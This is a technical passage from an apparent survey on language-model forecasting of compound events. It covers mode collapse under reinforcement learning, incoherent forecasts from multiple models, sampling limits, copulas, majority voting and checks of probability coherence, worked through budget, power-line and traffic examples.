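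They tested the new method on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where valid solutions are easy to find but good ones are rare. The Quality Ratio compares each solution with one from a strong conventional program, and invalid solutions score zero. The new method scored 43.9% on problems in text form, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with pictures, compared with 38.4%. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. On seven visual reasoning tests, the new method was only 0.3 percentage points better than GRPO.

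With the matching term but without the usual GRPO objective, the model scored 38.5% on the picture problems, almost the same as with GRPO alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the method needs both parts, one to push towards high rewards and the other to preserve alternatives.

A training method that improves exploration in route-finding doesn't necessarily produce better probabilities. Suppose a group of budget forecasts contains each possible outcome once, the reward is all-or-nothing, and α is 1, which is within the range that worked best. Once the result is known, the correct answer has a target share of 0.58 and the other two have 0.21 each. Averaged over the three possible results, the targets are 0.33, 0.31 and 0.36, which is flatter than the true 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. A forecaster trained towards these targets would be underconfident, though the flattening isn't a fault in route-finding,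 where the method was designed to keep good solutions available.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy has a similar problem. It raises the rewards for good answers that the starting model seldom gives, so that all good answers have equal probability in the target distribution. That suits a chemist looking for many different useful molecules, but a forecaster who counted all three budget outcomes as good would give each a probability of one third.

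The correction in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* fits forecasting better. It divides each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer. This cancels the advantage of frequent answers and makes the model's probabilities proportional to the rewards. With all-or-nothing grading, each answer's average reward is its joint probability, so the model would ideally give exactly 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. With a reward for each correct part, the same correction would give "passes, rise" 20% and the three impossible combinations a total of 48%. The paper's tests cover grid tasks, reasoning and molecule design, so applying the correction to forecasting is again an inference.

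### Training on stated probabilities

Developers can avoid much of this by having the forecaster state probabilities and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule. The forecaster can then give the same probabilities every time it is asked the same question, since one report can contain the whole distribution. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search the news and give a probability for every possible answer to a question, with a reward based on the Brier score. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 (squared errors are summed over all options, and lower is better). Its most likely answer was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

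Even with a proper reward, the training method can distort the forecast. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this moves the model away from the true probabilities q(k) and towards values proportional to q(k)/σ(k). Here σ(k) measures how much the scores of the model's sampled reports vary when outcome k happens, and a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero. If the scores varied half as much after "fails, rise" as after the other two outcomes, the budget target would become 0.23, 0.20 and 0.57.

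In their experiments, this step made the forecasts overconfident but hardly changed how often the top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence. Puri and colleagues also left the step out. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which trains a forecaster with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, subtracts the group's average without dividing by its spread. The choice of scoring rule may also matter. According to *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), proper rules all favour the same honest report but can differ in their effect on what a model learns when training is limited.

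These forecasters learn from one question at a time. Ye and colleagues' reward could cover a compound event, because it works for any list of outcomes where exactly one will happen, such as the six budget combinations. But their questions didn't combine events this way. Rewarding separate forecasts for the vote and yields wouldn't teach the model anything about how the two are connected.

*ParlayMarket* (2026) shows the problem in simulated betting markets. When traders could place parlays (bets that pay only if several events all happen), a pricing model that learned connections between events lost less money than any other model that wasn't given the true probabilities. When traders could bet only on single events, the model did badly because those bets didn't contain enough information to determine the connections.

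*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for several related questions together: an original question, its opposite, its alternatives, and broader or narrower versions of it. Training penalised a poor Brier score on the original question, probabilities that broke logical rules, and large departures from the first forecasts. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. When the model couldn't see the reasoning behind each forecast, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The model still gives a separate probability for each question, and the related questions are variants of one event, so it doesn't learn how a vote and a market move together.

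*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent across related inputs and points out that current objectives mostly treat each input independently. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, suggest rewarding a set of answers for how well their probabilities fit together, and mention list training as another option. They haven't trained a model with either method. Coherence alone would not be a sufficient reward because, as they note, a forecaster who is certain of one outcome is perfectly coherent. A model that always gave "fails, rise" a probability of 1 would pass every coherence check, so the reward also needs an accuracy term, like the one in Yuan and colleagues' reward.

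*TAPES* (2026) trains directly on joint outcomes, but for sequences of financial transactions and without a language model that writes forecasts. Its model uses several hidden cases. It treats the parts as independent within each case, multiplies their probabilities, and then takes a weighted average over the cases. Two cases are enough for the budget example. In the first, which has weight 0.60, the budget passes and yields fall with probability 0.53 or stay unchanged with probability 0.47. In the second, which has weight 0.40, the budget fails and yields rise. This mixture reproduces the table exactly. Because the training score is the probability of the complete outcome, training rewards the model for learning which results occur together.

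## Parts forecast separately and then combined

Many forecasting systems use a separate query or model for each part of a compound event and then combine the answers without accounting for how the parts are connected. The combined probabilities may not fit any single distribution, or may fit one with the wrong dependence between the parts.

Suppose one model forecasts the budget vote and another forecasts yields, and both get the marginal probabilities exactly right. The two forecasts are coherent, but they fit many joint distributions, in which the probability that the budget passes and yields rise can be anything from 0 to 0.40. A program that multiplies the forecasts, as if the parts were independent, gives this combination a probability of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, the highest of the six, although the combination is impossible. The true joint mode, "fails, rise", comes fourth, at 0.16.

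Calibrated forecasters can also produce probabilities that together fit no distribution. Suppose two candidates, A and B, start out equally likely to win. Two models each read a different report, and each report independently names the eventual winner 60% of the time. A system asks the first model how likely A is to win and the second how likely B is to win. If the first report names A and the second names B, both models give 60%, for a total of 120%. If the reports are the other way round, both give 40%. Each model is perfectly calibrated over many races, but in 48% of races their probabilities don't add up to 100%.

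### Four specialists and a total of 2.50

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four language models what kind of AI startup would have the largest US stock-market launch in 2026. The options were infrastructure, model labs, applications and other, so exactly one had to be right. Each model acted as the specialist for one option and saw only that option, as a yes/no question. The models gave probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50 instead of 1.

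The models in this test of 100 lists probably tended to overestimate whichever option they were asked about. Exactly one option in each list comes true, so calibrated answers would add up to 1 on average, but most of the totals were above 1. Kotawala describes each answer as well calibrated on its own question, which therefore seems unlikely.

One model can contradict itself in the same way if it answers related questions separately. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, although the second event can't happen without the first. They call this kind of incoherence "the rule rather than the exception".

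### When coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole

Some systems assign each question to one component and copy that component's answer into the final forecast. For these systems, Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent forecast if and only if every coherent answer from one component is compatible with every coherent answer from the others. If a logical rule linking questions from different components excludes any of these combinations, the final forecast can break the rule even when each component is coherent.

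Suppose one component forecasts the probability that the budget passes and another forecasts the probability that it fails. Each can give any number from 0 to 1 without contradicting itself, so the possible pairs fill a square, but only the pairs on the diagonal where the two numbers add up to 1 are coherent. The pair 0.60 and 0.60 is incoherent because it adds up to 1.20. If the second component forecast tomorrow's weather instead, every pair would be coherent.

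Whether the vote and yields can safely be forecast separately depends on which rules the system applies. If it treats the three zero-probability combinations as impossible, yields rise exactly when the budget fails, so both events must have the same probability, and forecasts of 0.40 and 0.45 would be incoherent. Without that rule, those forecasts would be coherent, but they still wouldn't determine how likely the two events are to happen together.

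### How often separate answers clash

To find out how common such clashes are, Kotawala had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B forecast 469 groups of logically related questions. A program first made each model's answers coherent within each group, so any contradiction in the combined forecasts would come from mixing the models. For each question, it then picked one of the four models at random and used that model's answer. It did this four times per group, which gave 1,876 combined forecasts.

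| Questions in the group | Incoherent combined forecasts |
|---|---|
| Several outcomes, exactly one of which happens | 94% |
| An event and its opposite | 66% |
| Two events, and whether at least one happens | 43% |
| Two events, and whether both happen | 33% |

In the first two kinds of group, the probabilities must add up to exactly 1, so almost any disagreement breaks the rule. The probability that two events both happen only has to fall within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.5 if the events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The figure for opposites would be even higher if the random choice hadn't given both questions to the same model about a quarter of the time.

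Disagreement between different models explains only part of this. When four runs of Claude Haiku replaced the four models, the average distance from the nearest coherent forecast was 22% to 60% of what it had been, depending on the kind of group. In a smaller test with three of the models, taking 32 samples per question instead of 8 didn't reduce the distance, so the contradictions aren't just sampling noise.

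Most of these experiments simulate a multi-model system by assigning questions at random. In a test closer to real use, Claude Haiku chose a specialist for each outcome and wrote context for it. The average distance over 20 lists was 0.113, compared with 0.231 under random assignment, but all 20 forecasts were incoherent.

Kotawala also reran the lists with exactly one correct outcome on stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The contradictions were smaller, with the average distance falling from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of the combined forecasts were incoherent, slightly more than before.

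### What the contradictions cost

An incoherent forecast matters little if the contradiction is tiny or if the user corrects it. Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the combined probabilities. Over 1,770 bets with known results, making the probabilities coherent first would have raised the natural logarithm of the payoff by an average of 0.115 per bet, equivalent to multiplying each payoff by about 1.12. For bettors whose strategies already made the probabilities coherent, the gain fell to 0.006, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

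Those two figures cover different sets of bets. The 0.115 includes bets without exactly one correct outcome, each scored as a gain of zero. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one correct outcome, the gains were 0.168 nats for the proportional bettor and 0.006 for the others. Correction made no measurable difference in the half of the bets with the smallest contradictions, but gained 0.221 nats per bet in the quarter with the largest.

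Even 0.168 may overstate the loss from incoherence. Nearly half of the total gain came from 162 bets on lists of exclusive outcomes, such as the four kinds of company. On those lists, a proportional bettor already corrects the probabilities by dividing each one by their total, which makes the shares add up to 1. The gain there therefore shows that one correction worked better than another.

### Three fixes, and averaging

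Kotawala tested three fixes on lists with exactly one correct outcome.

| Fix | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist gets web search results | 0.260 | 0.283 |
| Each specialist is told about the full list | 0.260 | 0.066 |
| Another language model combines the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 |

Web search left 20 of 30 lists no better or worse. The largest increase in total probability came on a question about the world's population in mid-2027, which had three possible ranges. The searches returned estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion, and each specialist then gave its own range a probability of around 0.7, which raised the total from 1.25 to 2.22.

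The other two fixes failed to remove the contradictions completely, but they reduced the average distance by 75% and 87%. They made some lists worse (5 of 30 and 7 of 100). In a larger test, showing each specialist the other outcomes reduced the distance from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding that the probabilities had to sum to 1 reduced it to 0.081, which was not a significant improvement, so the specialists mainly needed to know what the alternatives were. A planning model that could question the specialists repeatedly before submitting its own final numbers almost eliminated the problem, but it needed about five to seven times as many calls.

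Averaging complete forecasts avoids the problem. If four models each give coherent probabilities for every question, the averages are coherent too, because an average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. For example, if each model's probabilities for a list of exclusive outcomes add up to 1, so do the averages. But all four models have to answer every question, which takes four times as many queries as giving each question to one model.

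Averaging also doesn't use all of the models' information. In the race with two reports, the average correctly gives each candidate 50% when the reports disagree. But if both reports name A, A's true chance is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69%, while the average is only 60%.

### Ranking combinations of separately predicted paths

Forecasts for automated driving often start with several possible paths for each road user, each with a confidence score. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested a simple way to turn these into forecasts of whole traffic scenes. It multiplies the confidences of the paths in each combination,

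score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ,

and keeps the six combinations with the highest scores.

As with independent parts, the product is largest when each road user takes the path with the highest confidence. The method therefore always ranks this combination of individual modes first, even when two of the paths collide.

Suppose two cars approach an intersection from different directions. Each drives straight on with probability 0.4, waits with probability 0.3 and turns right with probability 0.3, but they never both drive straight on. Multiplying the separate probabilities still ranks "both drive straight on" first, at 0.16. The next four combinations, at 0.12 each, have one car driving straight on while the other waits or turns. A planner that used only the top combination would prepare for a collision that never happens, while one that used the top six would also consider several realistic outcomes.

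The program uses beam search, which always finds the top six combinations here. The confidences for the next road user are the same for every partial combination, so one that ranks below six others can't lead to a combination in the top six.

Konstantinidis and colleagues compared this method with models trained on whole scenes. They used Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 recorded traffic scenes, and gave each model five seconds of a scene and had it predict the next six. The final error below is the average distance between predicted and actual final positions in the best of six predicted scenes. The miss rate is the share of road users whose predicted position was too far off to count as correct.

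| Method | Final error (metres) | Miss rate | Collision rate | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate paths, recombined | 2.460 | 23.9% | 0.94% | 31.6 |
| Same model, trained on whole scenes | 2.515 | 26.6% | 0.93% | 16.3 |
| With a separate output network for each scene | 2.322 | 25.6% | 0.91% | 17.1 |
| With a transformer linking the predicted scenes | 2.197 | 24.5% | 0.85% | 19.5 |
| Generative model with the lowest error | 2.014 | 24.1% | 1.53% | 22.7 |

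The recombined paths did better than their unrealistic first choices might suggest, probably in part because the test counts only the best of six scenes. Changing only the training objective made the model's predictions less accurate. The whole-scene models beat recombination on final error only with a more flexible design.

The best generative model reduced the final error by 18%, but its collision rate was about 63% higher than that of the recombined paths. The model draws random values separately for each road user to create a scene, which may bring back some of the original problem. Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest trying a single random value shared by the whole scene.

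This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modelling dependence, because the new designs also changed the forecasts for individual road users. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with one joint forecast and removing only the pairing between the automated vehicle's paths and those of the surrounding traffic, which leaves the separate forecasts unchanged.

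### When separate forecasts are enough

Separate prediction is still more common in traffic-forecasting competitions because it takes less computation and is easier to evaluate, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), although newer competitions such as Argoverse 2's and Waymo's include joint tasks. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* calls separate prediction a pragmatic choice when each person's forecast is evaluated separately, but considers it less reliable for safety-critical uses such as autonomous navigation.

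Separate forecasts are enough for a reader who uses only one part or needs only an expected total, such as the expected number of seats. In the Argoverse test, the recombined paths had a lower miss rate than any other method in the table, despite their larger final error. But if the forecasts contradict each other, even a reader who needs a single number may have reason to distrust it. If the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 2.50, at least some of them must be much too high.

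They are also enough for many joint questions if the parts are nearly independent. For two events with probabilities p and q and correlation ρ,

P(both happen) = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If two events each have a probability of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.1, the probability that both happen is 0.275. Multiplying their individual probabilities gives 0.25, which is close enough for most purposes. In the forecast for control of Congress, the correlation between the two chambers was about 0.47, and multiplying gave less than half of the published probability that Republicans would hold both.

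A weak correlation matters much more when both events are rare. If an insurer covers two disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and the correlation is again 0.1, the chance that both happen that year is about 0.11%, about eleven times the product of their probabilities. Weak correlations also add up over many parts. With 100 yes/no parts at 50% each, the standard deviation of the number of yeses is 5 if the parts are independent and 16.5 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1.

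## Obtaining and reporting a distribution over joint outcomes

Suppose two power lines supply a hospital, and each has a 0.10 probability of failing in a coming storm. The hospital loses power only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that both lines fail is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If both lines run through the same forest, so that a storm usually brings down both or neither, that probability could be 0.08.

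| | Neither fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lines | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Strongly linked lines | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The part-by-part modes and the joint mode are "no failure" in both rows, but the hospital should act differently in each case. Suppose a backup generator costs $50,000 to rent and a blackout would cost $2 million. The generator prevents an average loss of $20,000 if the lines are independent and $160,000 if they are linked, so it is worth renting only if they are linked. Reporting the joint mode's probability could mislead a reader, because "no failure" is more likely when the lines are linked, even though a blackout is also more likely then. To work out the probability of a blackout, the reader also needs the marginal probabilities, which for the linked lines give 0.10 + 0.10 − (1 − 0.88) = 0.08.

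A forecaster can get joint probabilities from a language model by sampling whole scenarios, asking for a table of them, asking conditional questions, or adding dependence to separate forecasts of each part.

### Sampling whole scenarios and counting them

A program prompts the model for one complete scenario in a fresh conversation, assigns the answer to a combination of outcomes, and repeats this many times at a temperature of 1. The share of answers in each combination estimates its probability. This method doesn't require listing the combinations in advance, but the model must generate a full answer for every sample.

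When repeated sampling from a language model fails, it is usually because nearly all the answers are the same. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose between options with given probabilities, 200 times per task. It chose the likelier option every time when the probabilities were 70% and 30%, and the likeliest option 98% of the time when they were 50%, 30% and 20%. When the model answered opinion surveys in the role of people with various backgrounds, it gave the same answer in all 50 runs for 57% of the person-question pairs.

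Newer models do no better at choosing options in proportion to their probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave each of three commercial models 960 choices between two options with unequal probabilities. A model that matched the probabilities would have chosen the less likely option about 166 times. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it 6 times.

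Changing the settings doesn't fix this. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature as high as 10, which produced many unreadable answers and still didn't match the requested distributions. They also found that the order of the options in the prompt changed which one a model favoured. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined the probabilities inside a small model and found that it gave "heads" a probability of 68% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. On types of distribution that the model hadn't been trained on, the best change to prompting or decoding removed 19% of the error, and special training removed 36%.

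Most of these tests gave the model the probabilities. A forecaster has to produce its own, and a question like "what will happen?" invites a best guess. A model that believed the budget table but always gave its best guess would answer "fails, rise" every time, and the count would put that outcome at 100%. Taking more samples wouldn't reveal the mistake. (Training can also narrow a model's answers, as described earlier.)

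A random number from outside the model helps it sample. When Foster let the three commercial models request one, they chose the less likely option 168 to 179 times out of 960. But a model needs the probabilities before it can use the number, and a forecaster who has the whole table of probabilities gains nothing by sampling from it. Random numbers are more useful when there are too many combinations to list. The model could state probabilities for the first part, and a program could draw a result from them. The model would then state probabilities for the next part given that result. Drawing one map of the 35 Senate races this way would take 35 questions.

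A program can sometimes do all the sampling. Ye and colleagues instruct their forecasting agents to write a simulation and count the outcomes when uncertain quantities interact, such as polling errors in several races. Because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess", the agents are told to skip this step if they would have to invent the inputs.

Showing a model its earlier answers is less reliable. In Foster's test, Gemma 4 then tended to match the target proportions more closely than random sampling would. When an option had a target probability of one third, the model chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from random choice. The samples are therefore no longer independent, but this doesn't matter if the user wants only the proportions. Even when shown their earlier answers, the commercial models chose the likelier option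 nearly every time.

### Asking for a table

The user lists every combination once, adds a row for anything else, and asks for all the probabilities in one answer. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) includes a prompt like this, which asks for a probability for "exactly the listed outcomes" and forbids new ones. If the combinations are mutually exclusive, the prompt should also require the probabilities to add up to 1.

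Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. Descriptions were off by 0.03 on average, while samples from all eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time were off by at least 0.43. However, the prompts contained the target distribution, so the model mostly had to copy it. On the opinion surveys, where the model had to estimate the distribution itself, a single description was off by 0.22 from real people's answers, about half the error of 0.46 from pooling its individual answers. Very small models may not benefit at all, since the one Arabi and colleagues tested wrote lists that were as inaccurate as its samples.

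*SelfReflect* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it found that language models couldn't summarise their own range of answers unless they were first shown sampled answers. But it compared the summaries with the model's own samples, whereas Jang and colleagues compared the descriptions with an outside standard. If the samples are too narrow, an accurate summary of them is a poor forecast. Showing the model a few sampled scenarios may still help it identify possibilities missing from the user's list.

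Leaving out the row for "anything else" can change the other probabilities substantially. In FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical Outcomes for Two Stealth Labs*, a forecasting tool gave a 35% chance that the AI company Safe Superintelligence's first public release would be a research publication or demo, and a 22% chance that the company would release nothing by the end of 2028. If the "nothing" row had been left out and its 22% spread proportionally over the other rows, the 35% would have risen to 45%.

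A forecaster can give a table of joint probabilities in a single answer, but the table quickly becomes too long as parts are added. FutureSearch's tool accepts up to 50 outcomes, which is enough for five yes/no parts (32 combinations) but not six (64).

### Asking for one part, then the others

The forecaster asks how likely the budget is to pass, then how yields would move if it passed and if it failed. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the table, which is coherent if the probabilities for each question add up to 1.

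Asking for the probability of each part given every combination of earlier outcomes can take 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^m − 1 questions for m yes/no parts, or more than a million for 20 parts. A Bayesian network reduces the number by specifying which parts directly affect which others. If each part depends directly on at most two others, each part needs at most four questions, so 20 parts need at most 80. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) used language models to fill in the probabilities for 80 published networks, in fields from healthcare to finance. The models' estimates were a better starting point than equal probabilities. But the researchers gave the models the correct links between parts, which a forecaster would have to work out.

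They also combined the estimates with data. If a model gives a result a probability of q, and the result occurred in c of n past cases, the combined estimate is

(αq + c) / (α + n),

where α is the number of past cases that the model's opinion is worth. Suppose a model says that yields rise after a failed budget with probability 0.9, but they rose after only three of five past failures. With α = 10, the estimate is (9 + 3)/15 = 0.80.

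A common risk is that the model's forecast doesn't change with the condition. If it assigns a 0.40 chance to yields rising whether the budget passes or fails, the tree gives the same wrong result as multiplying separate forecasts. Small errors also compound across steps. If ten steps each have a conditional probability of 0.9 and the model estimates 0.8 for each, its estimate of the chance that all ten happen is 11% instead of 35%.

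### Adding dependence to separate forecasts

A copula is a function that joins marginal probabilities into a joint distribution without changing them. A Gaussian copula for the power lines gives each line a hidden value from a bell curve. A line fails if its value is among the lowest 10%, and correlation between the hidden values makes the lines tend to fail together. The forecaster gets the marginal probabilities, chooses the correlation, draws many pairs of hidden values, and counts how often both lines fail.

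It is easy to enter the wrong correlation. A 0.08 probability that both lines fail corresponds to a correlation of 0.78 between the failures but 0.96 between the hidden values. Entering 0.78 for the hidden values would give a probability of only 0.054 that both fail.

It is also hard to rule out combinations with a Gaussian copula. If the results are ordered from "passes" to "fails" and from "fall" to "rise", perfectly correlated hidden values reproduce the budget table exactly, but a correlation of 0.9 gives the impossible combinations 14% of the probability.

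Marginal forecasts don't contain the correlation, so it has to come from elsewhere. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, suggest past data or expert knowledge. A language model is another possible source. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) describes asking one to predict the correlation between two variables and using its token probabilities to get a distribution over possible values. For two power lines, it is simpler to ask how likely both are to fail.

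With m parts there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the 35 Senate races need 595 correlations. Drawing each part independently avoids estimating these correlations, but it is also an assumption about dependence, as *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) points out. *WIRED* (2026) compared linked and independent draws from the same separate forecasts and found linking useful.

### Majority voting over reasoning

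Majority voting, also called self-consistency, keeps the most common final answer from several chains of reasoning. The probability of an answer a is a sum over all chains z:

P(a) = the sum of P(z) × P(a | z) over all z.

There are far too many chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities, but we can estimate P(a) by sampling chains and taking the share that end in answer a. This works because sampling draws each chain in proportion to its probability. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, using 40 samples per question. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

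If the reader wants a scenario, the vote on a compound forecast must be on complete combinations. If the samples follow the budget table, separate votes on the two parts would again give "passes, rise", which is impossible.

Different wordings of an outcome are a problem here too, because they split the vote if the program counts only exact matches (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026, *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*). When an event has many parts, almost every combination may be different anyway, so it is more useful to vote on a summary, such as the number of seats.

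*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes a vote among them more likely to be wrong. A forecaster should therefore report how many samples gave each answer as well as the winning answer, but these counts can also be poorly calibrated. In tests of Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, *Dist2ill* (2025) found that the calibration error of the answer distribution fell from 82% with one chain of reasoning to 29% with ten, but only to 25% with 100.

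### How many samples to take

Suppose the samples are independent and follow the budget table. With n samples, the standard error of the difference between the shares of "fails, rise" (p = 0.40) and "passes, fall" (q = 0.32) is

√((p + q − (p − q)²) / n) = √(0.7136 / n).

The gap of 0.08 equals two standard errors when n = 4 × 0.7136 / 0.08² = 446, or about 450. With that many samples, the vote finds the joint mode about 98% of the time, compared with only about 65% for 40 samples. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

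These figures use the bell-curve approximation, under which a 95% success rate requires about 300 samples. Strict guarantees require more samples, 1,153 under a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) and 676 under a tighter bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025).

The number of samples needed depends on the decision. The hospital should rent the generator if the probability that both lines fail is above 0.025 ($50,000 divided by $2 million). If the true probability is 0.08, about 100 samples put the estimate two standard errors above that threshold. If it is 0.01, about 180 samples put it two standard errors below. Small samples can also miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 37% of sets of 100 samples.

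Sampling on this scale takes many tokens. In the diagnosis test by Puri and colleagues, each separate answer with a confidence took about 460 tokens, so 450 answers would take more than 200,000.

### What each format can answer

The table shows what a reader could learn about the budget example from each format. A range means that the reader can't work out the exact number from the report.

| Report | Yields rise | Budget passes and yields fall | Yields fall, if the budget passes |
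|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probabilities only | 0.40 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.53 |
| Joint mode with its probability | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 1 |
| Top two scenarios and a remainder of 0.28 | 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.53 to 1 |
| Conditional tree or full table | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 450 samples | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.06 |

A short list of scenarios is easy to read, but it needs to include the total probability of the scenarios it omits, since readers may otherwise assume that the list is complete. A conditional tree suits someone who will learn the result of the vote before acting on yields. But a reader who follows the likelier branch at each fork, as greedy decoding does, arrives at "passes, fall" and may mistake it for the most likely scenario.

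For events with many parts, a set of samples is usually the only practical way to report the joint distribution. A file of 100,000 Senate maps, with one bit for each race, takes less than half a megabyte. Readers can use it to estimate the chance of any combination that isn't too rare, including ones the forecaster never considered. Yet two thirds of the time-series models that Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed don't produce samples of complete paths. One family, Chronos, began with complete paths and later switched to separate ranges for each time step. Its developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts, but users must now add their own assumptions to estimate, for example, the chance that a five-day total exceeds a limit.

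### A complete report for the budget example

| Heading | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Question | Will parliament pass the budget, and how will the ten-year bond yield move the next day? "Unchanged" means a move of less than 0.02 percentage points. |
| Complete scenarios (exactly one will happen) | Budget fails and yields rise: 40%. Budget passes and yields fall: 32%. Budget passes and yields stay unchanged: 28%. Any other combination: 0%. |
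| Most likely scenario | Budget fails and yields rise. There is a 60% chance that something else happens. |
| If the budget passes | Yields fall: 53%. Yields stay unchanged: 47%. |
| If the budget fails | Yields rise: 100%. |
| Chances for the vote alone (not a scenario) | Passes: 60%, and yields then fall or stay unchanged. Fails: 40%, and yields then rise. |
| Chances for yields alone (not a scenario) | Rise: 40%, only if the budget fails. Fall: 32%, only if it passes. Unchanged: 28%, only if it passes. |
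| Source of the numbers | The forecaster stated one probability for each complete scenario. The other figures follow from those. |

The complete scenarios come before the separate chances, and each separate chance mentions the results that go with it. A reader who sees that the budget will probably pass and that yields are most likely to rise will then also see that the two can't happen together. If the numbers came from sampling, the last row should give the number of samples and the margin of error. A real forecaster should seldom put the other combinations at exactly 0%, and would probably add a row for a postponed vote. Before publication, a program should check that the numbers are consistent.

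## Checking whether stated probabilities fit together

A program can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other before anyone knows the outcome. It needs only the stated numbers and the logical relations between the questions, such as the fact that the budget can't both pass and fail. The table gives four rules, each with the correct numbers for the budget example and some numbers that break the rule.

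| Rule | Budget example | Numbers that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 1 | 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.40 = 1 | 0.60 for "passes" and 0.60 for "fails" |
| max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | "Passes" and "yields don't rise" each have 0.60, so both together must have between 0.20 and 0.60 (the true figure is 0.60) | 0.15 for both together |
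| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(B) × P(A, given B) | Passes, then fall: 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.32. Fall, then passes: 0.32 × 1 = 0.32 | 0.80 for "passes, given fall", which makes the second product 0.26 |
| P(B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) + P(not A) × P(B, given not A) | Yields rise: 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 for a rise, but 0.10 if the budget passes and 0.70 if it fails, which gives 0.34 |

In the second rule, the upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which can't exceed 1. The third rule is the chain rule written in both orders, and the fourth is the law of total probability.

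Probabilities can pass every check on pairs and still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three banks a 0.5 chance of failing and each pair a 0.1 chance of failing together. Every pair satisfies the second rule, but the chance that at least one bank fails would have to be at least 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, which is impossible.

A linear program catches such cases. It gives every joint outcome an unknown probability, requires these probabilities to be non-negative and add up to 1, and searches for values that reproduce all the stated numbers. A conditional forecast becomes an equation, such as P(passes and fall) = 0.53 × P(passes). *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that such a program checks everything the probability axioms imply for the questions asked. The budget example needs six unknowns, but a forecast with 20 yes/no parts needs about a million, so evaluators usually test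 small groups of questions.

The evaluator also has to get the logical relations between questions right. If parliament might postpone the vote, 0.55 for passing and 0.35 for failing are coherent, with 0.10 left for a postponement. A language model that writes the test questions can easily miss such a third outcome. Yuan and colleagues had a second model screen their generated questions, then reviewed 150 of the approved question groups by hand and found no errors.

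### A set of bets that always loses

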